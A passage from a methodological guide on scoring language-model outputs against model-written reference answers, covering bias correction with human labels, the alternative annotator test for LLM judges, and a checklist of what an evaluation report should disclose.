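If a team uses a threshold to turn ROUGE-L scores into right-or-wrong verdicts, the theorem applies unchanged, because it holds for any source of proxy verdicts. For scores on a continuous scale, Dorner and colleagues prove a narrower version, which covers only this type of correction and still requires people to mark answers as right or wrong. It also has a different condition. Each score is converted into the probability that people would accept an answer with that score, and the agreement expected from those probabilities must not exceed the candidate's accuracy.

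This limit hardly matters for most overlap scores, because their correlation with human marks on single answers is too low to come near it. The saving still can't exceed *ρ*² with this correction. The maximum is 8% for ROUGE-L on the botany answers, where the correlation is 0.29, and would be 46% for the German legal solutions, where it is 0.68.

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, had already tried essentially the same correction on ROUGE, BLEU and similar metrics. They used about 10,000 human judgements of news summaries and answers to questions. On one question-answering system, ROUGE-L correlated with human judgement at only 0.31. The correction saved 7% to 13% of the cost of human rating.

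They also found that inconsistent raters limit how many labels a metric can save. If *γ* is the variance between raters on the same answer divided by the variance between answers, each label used with a perfect metric is worth at most (1 + *γ*)/*γ* labels used without one. *γ* was 0.95 for the correctness of answers, so a perfect metric could have saved only about half of the labels. Asking raters to edit a summary until it was good, rather than give it an overall mark, cut *γ* from 1.00 to 0.36. Clearer questions for raters may therefore save as much work as a better metric.

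The correction is still worth applying to ROUGE-L scores on long answers because it removes the bias, but the corrected estimate won't be much more precise than one from the human labels alone.

### The alternative annotator test

Some teams want to know whether a model can take over the marking altogether. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, propose a test that asks whether the model is as good a choice as one more human rater. It needs at least three raters and usually 50 to 100 items, and has five steps:

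1. Leave out one rater. On each item, compare how well the model and that rater each agree with the remaining raters.
2. Calculate the share of items on which the model does at least as well as the rater, and the share on which the rater does at least as well as the model. Ties count for both.
3. Test whether the model's share is significantly higher than the rater's share minus an allowance, *ε*, for the model's lower cost.
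4. Repeat this for every rater, and adjust for the number of tests.
5. The model passes if it wins against at least half of the raters.

Suppose raters A and B accept an answer, C rejects it, and the model accepts it. If C is left out, the model agrees with both remaining raters and C agrees with neither, so the model wins the item. If A is left out, the model and A each agree with B but not with C, so they tie.

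Calderon and colleagues suggest an *ε* of 0.2 when the raters are experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers. The choice can decide the result, since the four GPT and Gemini models they examined failed on nearly every dataset at values below 0.05 and nearly always passed above 0.3. A model that passes with an *ε* of 0.2 may be noticeably worse than the experts it replaces. Choosing *ε* is a judgement about cost, so a team should do it before seeing the results.

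With the suggested values, at least one of six models from 2024 passed on eight of ten datasets. All six failed on the other two, comparisons of chatbot conversations and ratings of summaries, which are the closest to marking free text. In a smaller test, three models passed on the summaries after seeing four marked examples, but none passed on the conversations. Current models would probably do better.

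A model can also pass by giving most answers the most common mark. Experts gave 89% of the summaries full marks for consistency with the source. A small Mistral model that also gave most summaries full marks passed on consistency, while stronger models that used the whole scale failed. Calderon and colleagues offer a version of the test that gives rare marks more weight.

A variant of the test for written answers could help a team decide whether its reference model can replace human writers. Several people would answer the same 50 to 100 instructions as the model, and a similarity score such as BERTScore would measure whether the model's answers are as close to the people's answers as each person's are to the other people's. But a wrong answer in typical words could score well, so marking the answers for correctness is safer. Even if the model passes on correctness, using its answers as references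 can give one candidate an advantage over another, so the resulting scores still need the correction.

### What to disclose

Official guidance on reporting is still new. In early 2026 the US standards agency NIST asked for comments on a draft about automated benchmarks, and its announcement, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, describes consistent practices as "only beginning to emerge". Arawjo and Fiedler both offer checklists for judge models. Adapted to proxy references, with the problems from earlier sections added, a report should disclose:

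- **The references.** The reference model's exact version, the prompt, settings and dates, the treatment of refusals and cut-off answers, and the texts themselves. The report should state plainly that a model wrote them, and how many a person checked.
- **Links to the candidates.** Any candidate from the same company as the reference model, or known to have trained on its outputs.
- **The scoring.** For an overlap metric, the software, its version and every setting, including any threshold. For a judge, the model version and full prompt.
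- **The baselines.** Scores for a stock answer, mismatched pairs and a second answer from the reference model, and the ranking with another reference model.
- **The human labels.** How many there are for each candidate, how the team drew them, who the raters were, how well they agreed, and whether they could overrule the reference.
- **The result.** Raw and corrected scores with their intervals, and the number of wrong acceptances and wrong rejections for each candidate.

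*FinTradeBench* (Agrawal, Dutta and colleagues, 2026), a finance benchmark, comes close to this for its references and its judge. The researchers had several models answer 150 questions written by experts. A finance expert who couldn't see which model wrote which answer chose the best answer to each question and edited it where necessary. The researchers tuned a judge against the expert's ratings, fixed its settings, and then tested it on separate ratings that the judge had not influenced.

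The result of the worked example could be reported as follows: "The judge accepted 71% of 1,000 answers. After correcting the judge's rate with 100 randomly chosen human labels, we estimate that 59% of the answers are right (95% interval: 51% to 67%)."
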